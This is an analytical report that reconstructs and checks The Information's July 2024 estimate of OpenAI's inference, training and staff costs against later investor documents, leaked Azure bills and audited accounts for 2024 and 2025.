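# The Information's Estimate of OpenAI's 2024 Spending on Inference and Training

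## July 2024: what The Information reported and how it reached the figures

In July 2024 The Information estimated that OpenAI would spend nearly $4 billion that year on running its models and up to $3 billion on training them, against revenue of $3.5 to $4.5 billion. OpenAI did not publish its costs, and other outlets repeated the estimate within a day. Investor documents later showed a different split of the total, and audited figures now exist, but the July estimate is still a sensible starting point because enough of the calculation is public to check.

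A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer requests, both from ChatGPT users and from software developers who pay to use OpenAI's models in their own products through its API. The cost of inference rises with use, while the cost of training a model is the same however many people later use it. The Information's training category also includes what OpenAI paid for data.

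OpenAI rented its computing from Microsoft, which was also its main investor. Ed Zitron's *How Does OpenAI Survive?* reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion, paid in stages, in early 2023. It cites reporting by the news site Semafor that a significant part of the $10 billion was credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI therefore paid for some of its servers with credits from Microsoft's investment, so a $4 billion server bill does not mean OpenAI spent $4 billion in cash.

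Before July 2024, the best-known public estimate of the cost of running ChatGPT was about $700,000 a day. Patel and Ahmad (2023), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, published it on 9 February 2023 in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*. They calculated it by assuming 13 million users a day, 15 responses per user, about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per response, a model the size of GPT-3, and chips that were idle half the time and cost $1 an hour. The result was 28,936 chips and $694,444 a day, or roughly $250 million a year. Patel later cautioned that the figure was for GPT-3 and that the newer GPT-4 would cost more, according to Futurism's *No Free Prompt*.

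In the July estimate, ChatGPT runs on 290,000 chips, ten times as many as in Patel and Ahmad's older estimate. At $1.30 an hour each, the chips cost about $9 million a day, thirteen times the older figure. Growth in use may explain much of the increase, but the methods also differ. Patel and Ahmad started from guesses about users, whereas the July estimate starts from the machines and their rent.

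### Which figure rests on what

Amir Efrati and Aaron Holmes published *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year* on 24 July 2024. They based it on previously undisclosed internal financial data and on people involved in the business. They wrote that "if we're right", OpenAI would need to raise more cash in the next 12 months or so.

The inference figure appears to come from very few people. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, quoted the passage that explains it, which attributes the estimate to one person with knowledge of the server cluster that OpenAI rented from Microsoft. This person said the cluster had the equivalent of 350,000 Nvidia A100 chips, of which about 290,000 were powering ChatGPT. Zitron quotes another sentence from the article, which attributes the "nearly $4 billion" to a "person with direct knowledge of the spending" and dates it to March 2024. The two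 descriptions may refer to the same person.

The origin of the training figure is less clear because the retellings disagree. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* (2024), a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the $3 billion to a person with knowledge of the costs. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics attributes it to financial documents that The Information had seen. Ian Krietzberg, in *OpenAI is on track to lose $5 billion this year*, treats it as The Information's own estimate. In the passage Zitron quotes from the article, training costs "could balloon to as much as $3 billion", which gives an upper limit rather than the most likely amount.

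The reporters acknowledged that their $1.5 billion figure for staff was a guess. OpenAI had projected workforce costs of $500 million for 2023, a year in which it doubled its headcount to about 800. By July 2024 it had about 1,500 employees and nearly 200 open positions, and Efrati and Holmes scaled the cost up to match. Their estimate comes to about $1 million per employee, which Zitron found a little high but plausible, given what leading AI researchers earn. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, the estimate includes equity pay, which dilutes shareholders' stakes but doesn't use cash.

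### Rebuilding the $4 billion

The inference figure is the only large cost in the estimate that an outsider can reconstruct, using the fleet size, the hourly rent per chip and the number of hours in a year. The fleet contained a mix of chips equivalent to 350,000 Nvidia A100s (350,000 "A100-equivalents"). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* correctly gives the rent as $1.30 per A100 chip per hour.

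350,000 chips × $1.30 per chip-hour × 8,760 hours ≈ $3.99 billion

This matches "nearly $4 billion" almost exactly. The match shows how the parts fit together, but it is weak evidence that the total is right, because either the reporters multiplied the source's numbers themselves or the source supplied a total that already agreed with them. If the chip count were wrong, the total would be wrong too.

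The $4 billion often described as the cost of running ChatGPT covers the whole inference fleet, including whatever served developers and other uses. At this rent, the 290,000 chips that were powering ChatGPT cost about $3.3 billion a year, and the other 60,000 cost just under $700 million.

It is uncertain how many of the remaining 60,000 chips served developers. FutureSearch (2024), a forecasting company, used the same $1.30 price in an August 2024 analysis and estimated that OpenAI's API needed only about 12,300 A100-equivalents. If that estimate is close, most of the chips outside ChatGPT were used for something else or held in reserve. FutureSearch has since judged its conclusion about the API's profitability too optimistic, so its chip count also deserves some caution.

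The calculation includes rent for every chip for every hour of the year, so it gives the cost of a block of capacity without using a count of questions or answers. Including every hour is reasonable because Efrati and Holmes reported that the fleet ran at near full capacity. But a busy chip can serve many short answers or a few long ones, so the $4 billion is not enough to calculate a cost per question without further data on use.

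The estimate also assumes, based on what someone knew in March, that the number of chips and their hourly rent stay the same for twelve months. Both could change, so "on track to spend" is the right description. A change of ten cents in the hourly rent shifts the yearly bill by about $307 million, and each extra 10,000 chips held for a full year add $114 million. The Decoder noted that inference costs were expected to rise once Apple began sending iPhone users' queries to ChatGPT. But Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thought inference could become much cheaper as the technology improved, according to a condensed translation of the article by 腾讯科技 (2024), the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent.

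### Microsoft's discount

The DeepLearning.AI summary gives the rent as $10.30 an hour for an eight-chip server. That is $1.29 an hour per chip, so the two reported prices agree to within rounding. The summary also gives Azure's public prices for such a server, which are $13.64 an hour on a three-year plan and $27.20 on a pay-as-you-go basis. The Next Platform (2024), a publication on high-performance computing, independently lists $27.197 on demand and $22.62 on a one-year plan. The fleet of 350,000 chips would fill 43,750 such servers, and its yearly cost depends heavily on which price applies.

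| Price | Per server-hour | Per chip-hour | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported rate | $10.30 | $1.29 | $3.95 billion |
| Azure, three-year plan | $13.64 | $1.71 | $5.23 billion |
| Azure, one-year plan | $22.62 | $2.83 | $8.67 billion |
| Azure, pay as you go | $27.20 | $3.40 | $10.42 billion |

OpenAI paid 62% less than a customer renting without a commitment, and about a quarter less than one who committed for three years. The three-year price is the fairer comparison, since OpenAI was a permanent customer and far larger than most. 腾讯科技 says the discounted rent covered little more than Microsoft's cost of operating the servers. That may be true, but it cannot be confirmed from public prices without knowing Microsoft's margin. The $4 billion is what OpenAI owed under a private arrangement with Microsoft, its investor. A competitor renting the same machines at public rates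 would have owed at least $1.2 billion more.

Several retellings got these numbers wrong. Data Center Dynamics and 腾讯科技 both turned the 350,000 chips into 350,000 servers, rented at $1.30 an hour each. The A100 servers in question hold eight chips each, so renting 350,000 of them at the reported $10.30 an hour would have cost $31.6 billion a year, several times OpenAI's revenue. Both accounts kept the original total only because they applied the price of one chip to a whole server.

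Other outlets reported forecasts as money already spent. 腾讯科技 wrote that OpenAI had spent the nearly $4 billion by March. PC Gamer's *Report claims that OpenAI has burned through $8.5 billion on AI training* treats the year's projected costs as already spent. It also repeats the old figure of $700,000 a day and concludes that OpenAI ought to be profitable, which the other figures in the article contradict. heise online's *OpenAI threatened with losses of 5 billion US dollars* (2024) describes the whole $7 billion for training and inference as spending on developing new models, but more than half of it was for running existing ones.

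### The training figure

No comparable calculation supports the $3 billion. 腾讯科技 does give one hardware figure, a training cluster equivalent to about 120,000 A100 chips in the first quarter of 2024, before Microsoft added more. If OpenAI paid the same $1.30 an hour for each chip, a full year would cost about $1.37 billion, less than half of the reported ceiling. Payments for data and the added machines would have to make up the other $1.6 billion or so. That is possible, given how fast OpenAI was expanding, but retellings of the article include no breakdown.

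The history of the training budget supports the same conclusion. OpenAI had planned to spend $800 million, then sped up its training and spent considerably more. Krietzberg places this in 2024, while 腾讯科技 places it in 2023 and adds that OpenAI expected training costs to double in 2024. 腾讯科技 is probably right. Krietzberg quotes The Information as writing that OpenAI "ended up spending considerably more", which is an odd way to describe a year only half over. And if $3 billion was a doubling, training in 2023 cost about $1.5 billion, considerably more than the planned $800 million.

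### Revenue and the projected loss

Inference at $4 billion, training at $3 billion and staff at $1.5 billion total $8.5 billion in operating costs. This sum uses the maximum figure for training. It has no separate line for costs such as marketing or offices, although Zitron supposed the staff figure might cover some overheads.

The revenue side began with a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In June 2024 The Information reported that he had told staff that annualized revenue, meaning the past month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had reached $3.4 billion. It had been $1.6 billion in late 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI On Pace For $3.4 Billion in Annual Revenue, CEO Says* (2024) confirmed the number through a person familiar with the meeting and split it into about $3.2 billion from OpenAI's own products and $200 million from access to its models through Azure. According to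 The Decoder's *OpenAI revenue doubles to $3.4 billion in six months, report says*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the figures "inaccurate" but did not explain what was wrong with them. The denial carries little weight without an explanation, since two outlets reported the same number from the same meeting.

In July, Efrati and Holmes used a monthly revenue figure of $283 million, a twelfth of $3.4 billion. ChatGPT brought in about $2 billion a year. Developers paid about $80 million a month through the API as of March, or nearly $1 billion a year. FutureSearch put API revenue at only about $41 million a month in June, but that was an outside estimate, and The Information had access to internal data.

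Reaching the forecast $3.5 to $4.5 billion in 2024 revenue would have required continued growth. 腾讯科技 mentions revenue of about $1 billion for the year so far. If that covers the first half, six more months at $283 million each would have brought the year to only $2.7 billion. Monthly revenue had grown about 3.5-fold over the previous year, and the same pace through December would have added roughly $2.5 billion, for a total near $3.5 billion, the bottom of the range. Reaching the top would have required faster growth.

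With costs of $8.5 billion, the loss is $4 billion if revenue is $4.5 billion and $5 billion if revenue is $3.5 billion. The headline figure of $5 billion therefore combines the highest training cost with the lowest revenue. Zitron mistakenly writes that a $5 billion loss assumes revenue at the higher end and could grow to $6 billion or more. The article's numbers do not support either claim.

At the low end of the revenue range, inference alone would have cost OpenAI $1.14 for every dollar of revenue, so the company would have lost money even without training models or employing anyone. At the high end, inference would have cost 89 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving about $500 million for everything else.

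ChatGPT looks worse than the company average on these figures, with $3.3 billion in chip rental against about $2 billion in sales. Most of its users paid nothing, as 腾讯科技 points out, so their questions required chips without adding revenue. But this compares a full year's rent for the March fleet with sales that were growing quickly. It also treats any chips that served free users as a cost of the current product, though OpenAI may have seen them as spending to attract future subscribers.

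## Autumn 2024 to 2025: investor documents reverse the split

While raising money in September 2024, OpenAI showed potential investors its financial statements and forecasts. The New York Times and The Information both saw the documents and reported on them within weeks. The July estimate had put inference at $4 billion and training at $3 billion. The investor documents showed about $2 billion for inference and at least twice as much for the computing used to develop models.

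The Times reported first, on 27 September. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) repeats its main figures for 2024, which were revenue of $3.7 billion, of which ChatGPT would bring in $2.7 billion, and a loss of $5 billion excluding stock pay. The biggest cost was computing power from Microsoft. CNBC then confirmed the revenue and the loss through a person close to OpenAI, though it had not seen the documents. Its report, carried by NBC New York, says the Times relied on a financial professional's analysis of the documents, which did not fully explain "several large expenses". The $5 billion is therefore partly an outsider's interpretation of OpenAI's accounts.

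On 9 October, The Information published a more detailed report, Weinberg's (2024) *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, which The Decoder summarizes in *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. OpenAI had a gross margin of 41%, so it kept 41 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of delivering its products. It had used only $340 million of cash in the first half of the year. The margin is hard to reconcile with the July estimate, because $4 billion of inference spending against $3.7 billion of revenue would give a gross margin of about minus 8%.

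### The cost lines

No single public report contains every cost in the documents, but several secondhand accounts together give a nearly complete list. *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position*, a column by Alex Kantrowitz in TheWrap, takes five figures from The Information's report: $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference, $500 million for data, $700 million for salaries and a $700 million payment to Microsoft. A reader who had The Information's cost table also listed hosting, marketing and administration in comments on *OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024*, a forum post summarizing an article by Zitron. The research organization Epoch AI adds the final item, $1 billion of research compute amortized over "multiple years", and gives a more precise $1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI credits its compute figures to The Information and the Times together, so it is unclear which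 published the $1.8 billion first.

| Cost in 2024 | July estimate | Investor documents |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Training | up to $3.0 billion, including data | $3.0 billion |
| Research compute, amortized | no separate line | $1.0 billion |
| Data | part of training | $0.5 billion |
| Hosting | no separate line | $0.4 billion |
| Staff | $1.5 billion, with stock pay | $0.7 billion, without stock pay |
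| Payment to Microsoft | no separate line | $0.7 billion |
| Administration | no separate line | $0.6 billion |
| Sales and marketing | no separate line | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $8.5 billion | $9.0 billion |

The totals are close only because large differences cancel out. The documents show $2.2 billion less for inference and $800 million less for staff than the July estimate, but they also include $3.5 billion in cost categories that the estimate lacked. Both put the loss at about $5 billion, but this agreement is not good evidence that the July estimate had the individual costs right.

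*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites The Information for a third inference figure, $2.4 billion of "inference compute and hosting". This is probably the $1.8 billion figure rounded to $2 billion, plus $400 million for hosting. With inference at $1.8 billion, the costs add up to $9.0 billion, which equals The Information's rounded revenue of $4 billion plus the $5 billion loss.

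Based on the same lines, the reported gross margin of 41% probably subtracts only inference and hosting, since taking their $2.2 billion from revenue of $3.7 billion leaves 40.5%. If OpenAI had also subtracted its payment to Microsoft, the margin would have been about 22%. Epoch AI subtracts only inference and gets roughly 50%. All of these margins are positive, which counts against Zitron's claim that OpenAI lost money on every paying customer. Readers of the forum post pointed out that OpenAI spent less on running its models than it earned.

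The $1.8 billion may not cover everyone who used ChatGPT. In late 2025, Sri Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users only, was roughly 35% in January 2024 and about 52% at the end of that year. If it stayed between those values, serving paying users cost 48% to 65% of revenue, or $1.8 to $2.4 billion. That would account for the entire inference estimate and leave nothing for the much larger number of free users.

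The marketing line for 2024 is only $300 million, which seems too small to contain the missing cost, though Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counted inference for free users as sales and marketing in the first half of 2025. Either the training and research lines contain some of the missing cost, or the reported costs leave it out. This is a deduction from two separate leaks, whose margins may not be strictly comparable, but it would help explain why a later leak put inference in 2024 at nearly $3.8 billion.

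OpenAI also had a reason to report low inference costs. TheWrap quotes The Information's report that OpenAI was emphasizing a measure of profitability that excluded training costs. Without the $3 billion for training, the year's loss falls from $5 billion to $2 billion. Any computing that OpenAI classified as training improved both that measure and the gross margin. Nothing in the reports shows that OpenAI misclassified costs, but the company itself decided how to divide them between training and inference in documents meant to attract investors.

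### Why OpenAI used so little cash

A loss of $5 billion a year averages $2.5 billion per half-year, about seven times the $340 million of cash that OpenAI used in the first half of 2024. Costs were rising, so OpenAI probably spent less in the first half than in the second, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The Azure credits that came with Microsoft's investment probably explain most of the gap between OpenAI's loss and its cash burn. OpenAI recorded server rent as a cost, which increased its loss, but it could pay the bill with credits instead of cash.

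The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cites a TechCrunch report that credits covered much of the cost of training, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. A rough calculation is consistent with this. Half of the $9 billion in yearly costs is $4.5 billion, including $2 billion for training and research compute. If credits covered all $2 billion, OpenAI needed $2.5 billion in cash for everything else. With about $1.85 billion in revenue, it would have burned around $650 million, which is much closer to $340 million than the half-year loss is. Credits for some of the inference could explain the remaining difference.

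The amount of credits is unknown. Zitron wrote in early 2025 that it was unclear whether OpenAI was still using credits from Microsoft's 2023 investment or had begun paying cash. Siegler adds in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* that some of the new $6.6 billion funding round might also consist of credits, which makes the real burn hard to calculate. Press reports have sometimes confused cash burn with the forecast loss. Shortly after the round closed, Kate Clark and Kalley Huang wrote in The Information that OpenAI "may possibly burn $5 billion this year", but $5 billion was the forecast loss.

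The low cash burn is therefore a poor measure of how much computing OpenAI used. Once the credits ran out, OpenAI would have to pay cash for the same servers.

### Epoch AI's reconstruction

Amortization can also hide spending, because a company that spreads a cost over several years reports only part of it in the first. The $1 billion for research compute is such a partial charge. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's actual 2024 compute spending. It had to guess the amortization period and assumed two years, so it counted the $1 billion charge as $2 billion of spending.

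Epoch AI then added the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. The result is $5 billion of R&D compute, meaning all the computation used to develop models. The length of the schedule changes that result considerably:

| Treatment of research compute | Research compute | R&D compute | Total with inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
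| The $1 billion charge alone | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5.8 billion | 31% |
| Two-year schedule | $2 billion | $5 billion | $6.8 billion | 26% |
| Three-year schedule | $3 billion | $6 billion | $7.8 billion | 23% |

The method also assumes that the whole charge came from research done in 2024. If OpenAI was already amortizing research from 2023, some of the $1 billion belonged to the earlier year. For example, if it used a two-year schedule and its research spending doubled from 2023 to 2024, it spent about $1.3 billion on research compute in 2024, not $2 billion. R&D compute is still more than twice as large as inference in all of these cases, provided that OpenAI's categories are right.

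Epoch AI's total of about $7 billion matches the July estimate, but the ratio of inference to development changes from 4:3 to 2:5. The match depends on the two-year assumption, and the July figure also includes data payments and uses the upper limit for training. The $3 billion for training hardly changed. The split reversed because the inference estimate fell by half and the newer figures include a line for research, which the July estimate lacked.

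One possible explanation is that OpenAI also did development work on some of the servers that the July estimate counted as inference. Developers also run finished models, for example to generate synthetic training data, and an accountant could reasonably book that work as research. No public source confirms that this happened on a large enough scale to explain the difference.

Epoch AI cautions against treating the figures as completely reliable, partly because the documents date from September 2024 and the last quarter was a projection. But it finds the total plausible, because a company with $3.7 billion in revenue and very large losses must have spent far more than $4 billion, and computing was its main expense. Epoch AI also notes that the $1.8 billion presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

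The breakdown draws on Epoch AI's *AI Companies*, a dataset compiled from company statements and press reports, so it is not an independent measurement of OpenAI's computing. The dataset includes a warning about differences in accounting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, again gives R&D the larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2024, with a roughly even split in 2025. This comparison also relies on reported figures.

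### The cost of the final training runs

Most of the $5 billion did not go into training the models OpenAI released. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model's final training run, the single run that produces the released version. Since companies release models some time after training them, it counted models released between about the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the machines than about the amount of computation, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rent per chip. The chips were Nvidia H100s, the generation after the A100. Epoch AI based their number on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another firm's estimate. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024. Epoch AI gave a range for each quantity,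 with a 10% chance that the true value was below the range and a 10% chance that it was above.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The middle column uses geometric means, which suit quantities that are multiplied together. Ordinary averages would give about $480 million. The two extremes are unlikely, since all three values would have to be low or high at once. Zitron cites a Wall Street Journal report that each six-month training run for Orion, the model he identifies with GPT-4.5, cost around $500 million. That is reasonably close.

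The other models were much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 10 and 50 septillion arithmetic operations (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a March 2026 follow-up, converts operations into dollars by dividing their number by the speed the chips actually reach, then multiplying the resulting hours by the hourly rent. It assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Using values near the middle of all these ranges, training GPT-4o cost about $58 million.

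Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for all the released models cost roughly $500 million in total, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Even if GPT-4.5 cost the full $1.19 billion, final runs would account for only about a quarter of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute. The follow-up also found that final runs took a minority of R&D compute at two smaller Chinese companies.

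The 9.6% is a share of spending, and final training's share of computation is probably higher. Chips sit idle more often during research, while researchers fix failed jobs or wait between experiments, so a dollar spent on research usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

Epoch AI calculated the other 90% by subtracting the final runs from the reported total, so it includes any cost that OpenAI wrongly placed under training or research. If $2 billion of that remainder were really inference for free users, R&D compute would fall to $3 billion and the final runs' share would rise to about 16%.

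## November 2025 to June 2026: leaked Azure figures and audited accounts

In November 2025 Ed Zitron published figures from leaked documents on OpenAI's use of Microsoft Azure. According to these, OpenAI's inference bill for 2024 was $3.77 billion, close to the July estimate of nearly $4 billion and about twice the figure in the investor documents. In June 2026 Zitron published OpenAI's audited accounts, in which no single line for serving customers reaches $3.77 billion.

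The Azure documents cover seven quarters, from January 2024 to September 2025. Zitron discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing them in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the newspaper. The figures use accrual accounting, so each amount belongs to the quarter in which OpenAI used the servers, regardless of when it paid for them. Late payments therefore can't explain why the total differs from other sources' figures.

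The table compares the 2024 bills with the cost of the fleet in the July estimate, 350,000 A100-equivalents at $1.30 an hour each. The last column shows how many chips OpenAI could have rented at that price for the amount of each bill.

| 2024 | Azure inference bill | Constant fleet of 350,000 | Chips the bill would rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $547 million | $994 million | 193,000 |
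| Second quarter | $748 million | $994 million | 264,000 |
| Third quarter | $1,005 million | $1,005 million | 350,000 |
| Fourth quarter | $1,467 million | $1,005 million | 511,000 |
| Year | $3,767 million | $3,997 million | 330,000 on average |

The yearly totals are within 6% of each other, but the third quarter is the only one in which the figures match. They match to the last digit, which must be partly luck because the chip count was a round number from months earlier. The July estimate was about $690 million too high for the first half of the year and $460 million too low for the second, so the errors mostly cancelled out. If the reporters had seen the first-quarter bill and assumed it would stay the same, they would have estimated $2.2 billion.

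The mismatch is largest around March, when The Information's source described the cluster. At $1.30 per chip-hour, the 290,000 chips said to be powering ChatGPT would have cost $823 million over the first quarter, about 50% more than OpenAI's entire inference bill. Growth within the quarter doesn't explain the gap, because even the second-quarter bill would have covered only 264,000 chips at that price. Microsoft may have reserved the full cluster before OpenAI needed all of it, some of the machines may have been used for research, or the price may have been lower.

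In the Azure documents, OpenAI's bill for inference had already reached $2.3 billion by the end of September 2024, when the company was showing its figures to investors. The investor documents gave $1.8 billion for the whole year. A bad forecast cannot explain this gap. OpenAI was either counting a narrower set of costs than Azure was, or putting part of the same bill under another heading.

### Microsoft's share of revenue

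The Azure documents also seemed to show that OpenAI earned far less than it had reported. Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue and received $493.8 million in 2024, which implies revenue of $2.47 billion, about $1.2 billion below the reported $3.7 billion. Zitron described the revenue as "at least" $2.47 billion and acknowledged that payments from Microsoft to OpenAI might be missing, but he could not reconcile the two numbers.

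There were such payments. According to a source quoted in TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft*, Microsoft gave OpenAI about 20% of its own revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The leaked amounts were what Microsoft kept after subtracting those payments:

20% of OpenAI's revenue − Microsoft's payments to OpenAI = $493.8 million

Because Microsoft's payments to OpenAI are subtracted, multiplying the result by five gives a minimum for OpenAI's revenue. Figures from earlier leaks fit this equation well. The investor documents put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $700 million in 2024, which leaves about $206 million for Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. That is close to Bloomberg Law's June 2024 figure of about $200 million a year for OpenAI's revenue from access to its models through Azure.

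The audited accounts show that OpenAI's 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion. The leaked documents are consistent with this, which also gives some reason to trust their inference figures.

For 2025 the floor was even further below OpenAI's actual revenue. It came to $4.33 billion for the first nine months, and in early 2026 Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, was treating that as the company's actual revenue. If that were right, OpenAI would have needed $8.7 billion in the last three months to reach its audited full-year revenue of $13.07 billion. But its monthly revenue at the end of the year was about $2 billion, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a report on the accounts by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

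Microsoft's return payments don't explain the whole gap in 2025. A 20% share of OpenAI's reported first-half revenue of $4.3 billion is $860 million, but the Azure documents show $455 million. The difference is $405 million, while Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in the entire year, according to the audited accounts. Some of OpenAI's revenue may have been exempt from the share.

### The audited accounts for 2024

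The audited accounts are the best evidence on OpenAI's total costs. Zitron (2026) published the main line items on 15 June in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* that the Financial Times independently verified the documents.

| 2024 | July estimate | Audited accounts |
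|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.5 to $4.5 billion | $3.70 billion |
| Inference / cost of revenue | $4.0 billion | $2.65 billion |
| Training / research and development | up to $3.0 billion | $7.81 billion |
| Staff | $1.5 billion | no separate line |
| Sales and marketing | no separate line | $1.11 billion |
| Administration | no separate line | $0.91 billion |
| Total costs | $8.5 billion | $12.48 billion |
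| Operating loss | $4 to $5 billion | $8.78 billion |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | no separate line | $5.09 billion |

The Information's July estimate was about right on revenue but much too low on costs. OpenAI spent 47% more than the projected $8.5 billion, even though that projection used the upper limit for training costs.

The projected loss of $5 billion looks accurate only when compared with the last line of the accounts. OpenAI's net loss, after interest and other items, was $8.84 billion. The accounts then assign $3.74 billion of it to "noncontrolling members", leaving $5.09 billion. This is routine in consolidated accounts, where a parent company includes all the revenue and costs of a business it controls, then assigns part of the result to the business's other owners. Zitron found this step unclear and described it as a removal of costs, but it doesn't change how much was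 spent. The July estimate made no such division, so it should be compared with the operating loss of $8.78 billion, which it understated by at least $3.8 billion.

The investor documents also showed a loss of about $5 billion, but that figure left out stock pay and spread the cost of some research computing over several years. The three sources used different methods to get nearly the same number, so their agreement is weak evidence of OpenAI's actual costs.

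### Why research and development is more than training

A research and development line normally includes researchers' salaries and stock, and OpenAI's probably includes data as well, so the $7.81 billion figure does not show that training cost more than twice the $3 billion estimate. TechSpot comes close to reading it that way, describing the line as likely a reflection of training costs and payments to infrastructure partners.

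In the investor documents, training, amortized research compute and data total $4.5 billion. Adding the salaries of all employees, not just researchers, brings the total to $5.2 billion, which is $2.6 billion less than the audited figure. Stock pay could account for much of the difference. There is no public figure for stock pay in 2024, but OpenAI awarded employees $6 billion in stock in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. The audited accounts may also expense research compute all at once instead of amortizing it. That would add another $1 billion, using Epoch AI's assumption of a two-year amortization schedule.

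For 2025, the accounts show how much of each line item came from Microsoft, which is the closest available thing to a separate figure for computing.

| 2025 | Total | Charged by Microsoft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion | $1.45 billion |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | $8.59 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | $5.20 billion |
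| Administration | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | $1.53 billion |
| Total | $33.98 billion | $17.21 billion | $16.77 billion |

Microsoft's charges were 55% of research and development spending. The same share in 2024 would have been $4.3 billion, more than the July estimate's upper limit for training and somewhat less than Epoch AI's $5 billion for R&D compute. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's mix of suppliers and staff changed between the two years. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion most likely went on training, but the figure would also include experiments and failed runs. Some of it may not have been cash. 财联社 cites a person familiar with the accounts who calculated an underlying loss of $8 billion for 2025 by excluding Microsoft computing credits and other non-cash items.

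### Fitting the inference figures together

OpenAI later gave investors another set of inference figures. Muppidi (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* that the company's inference costs quadrupled to $8.4 billion in 2025, which implies about $2.1 billion in 2024.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| July estimate | $4.0 billion | |
| Azure documents | $3.77 billion | $8.67 billion in nine months |
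| Investor documents | $1.8 to $2.4 billion | |
| Muppidi | about $2.1 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Audited cost of revenue, including other costs | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |

The two sources that describe servers rented from Microsoft put OpenAI's 2024 inference spending at nearly $4 billion, while those that come from OpenAI's own books put it at around $2 billion. The audited cost of revenue fits the lower figure. Sevilla and colleagues note that standard accounting would include Microsoft's revenue share in this line. Subtracting that share, which was $0.5 billion net or $0.7 billion gross, leaves about $2 billion for inference and hosting, close to the $2.2 billion in the investor documents.

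Sales and marketing plus cost of revenue comes to $3.76 billion, within $10 million of the Azure total. The two headings could contain almost all of the Azure inference only if neither included any advertising, sales staff or payment to Microsoft. If the revenue share took up $0.5 billion and marketing took up the $0.3 billion given in the investor documents, at least $0.8 billion of the Azure inference must be elsewhere in the accounts, most likely in research and development.

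The evidence for 2025 is stronger because both sets of figures concern the same supplier. Microsoft charged OpenAI $6.57 billion under cost of revenue and marketing in the full year. The Azure documents show $8.67 billion of inference by September, which is at least $2.1 billion more than those full-year charges. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's inference came to $12.3 billion and the gap to $5.7 billion. Any revenue share within Microsoft's charges would widen the gap. Spending with other cloud companies can't explain it, since neither figure includes that spending.

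One explanation is that OpenAI records much of its inference as research. This would include generating synthetic data and training reasoning models. Training a reasoning model involves running it on many problems and rewarding good answers, so a server can technically be doing inference while the purpose is to build the next model. Microsoft's research and development charge of $10.59 billion is large enough to include even the larger excess. The explanation is unconfirmed, but it would mean that both sets of figures could be correct.

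Some of the missing inference spending could also be recorded as marketing. Sevilla and colleagues place the cost of serving free users there because reported marketing costs rose from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025. Muppidi attributes $3.9 billion of the $8.4 billion for 2025 to free users and $4.5 billion to paying users, who make up only about 5% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users.

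The audited figures fit this suggestion well. Inference for paying users plus a 20% revenue share comes to about $7.1 billion, most of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue. The $3.9 billion for free users would fit within the $5.73 billion for marketing. In 2024, too, the audited marketing figure is $0.8 billion larger than the one OpenAI showed investors.

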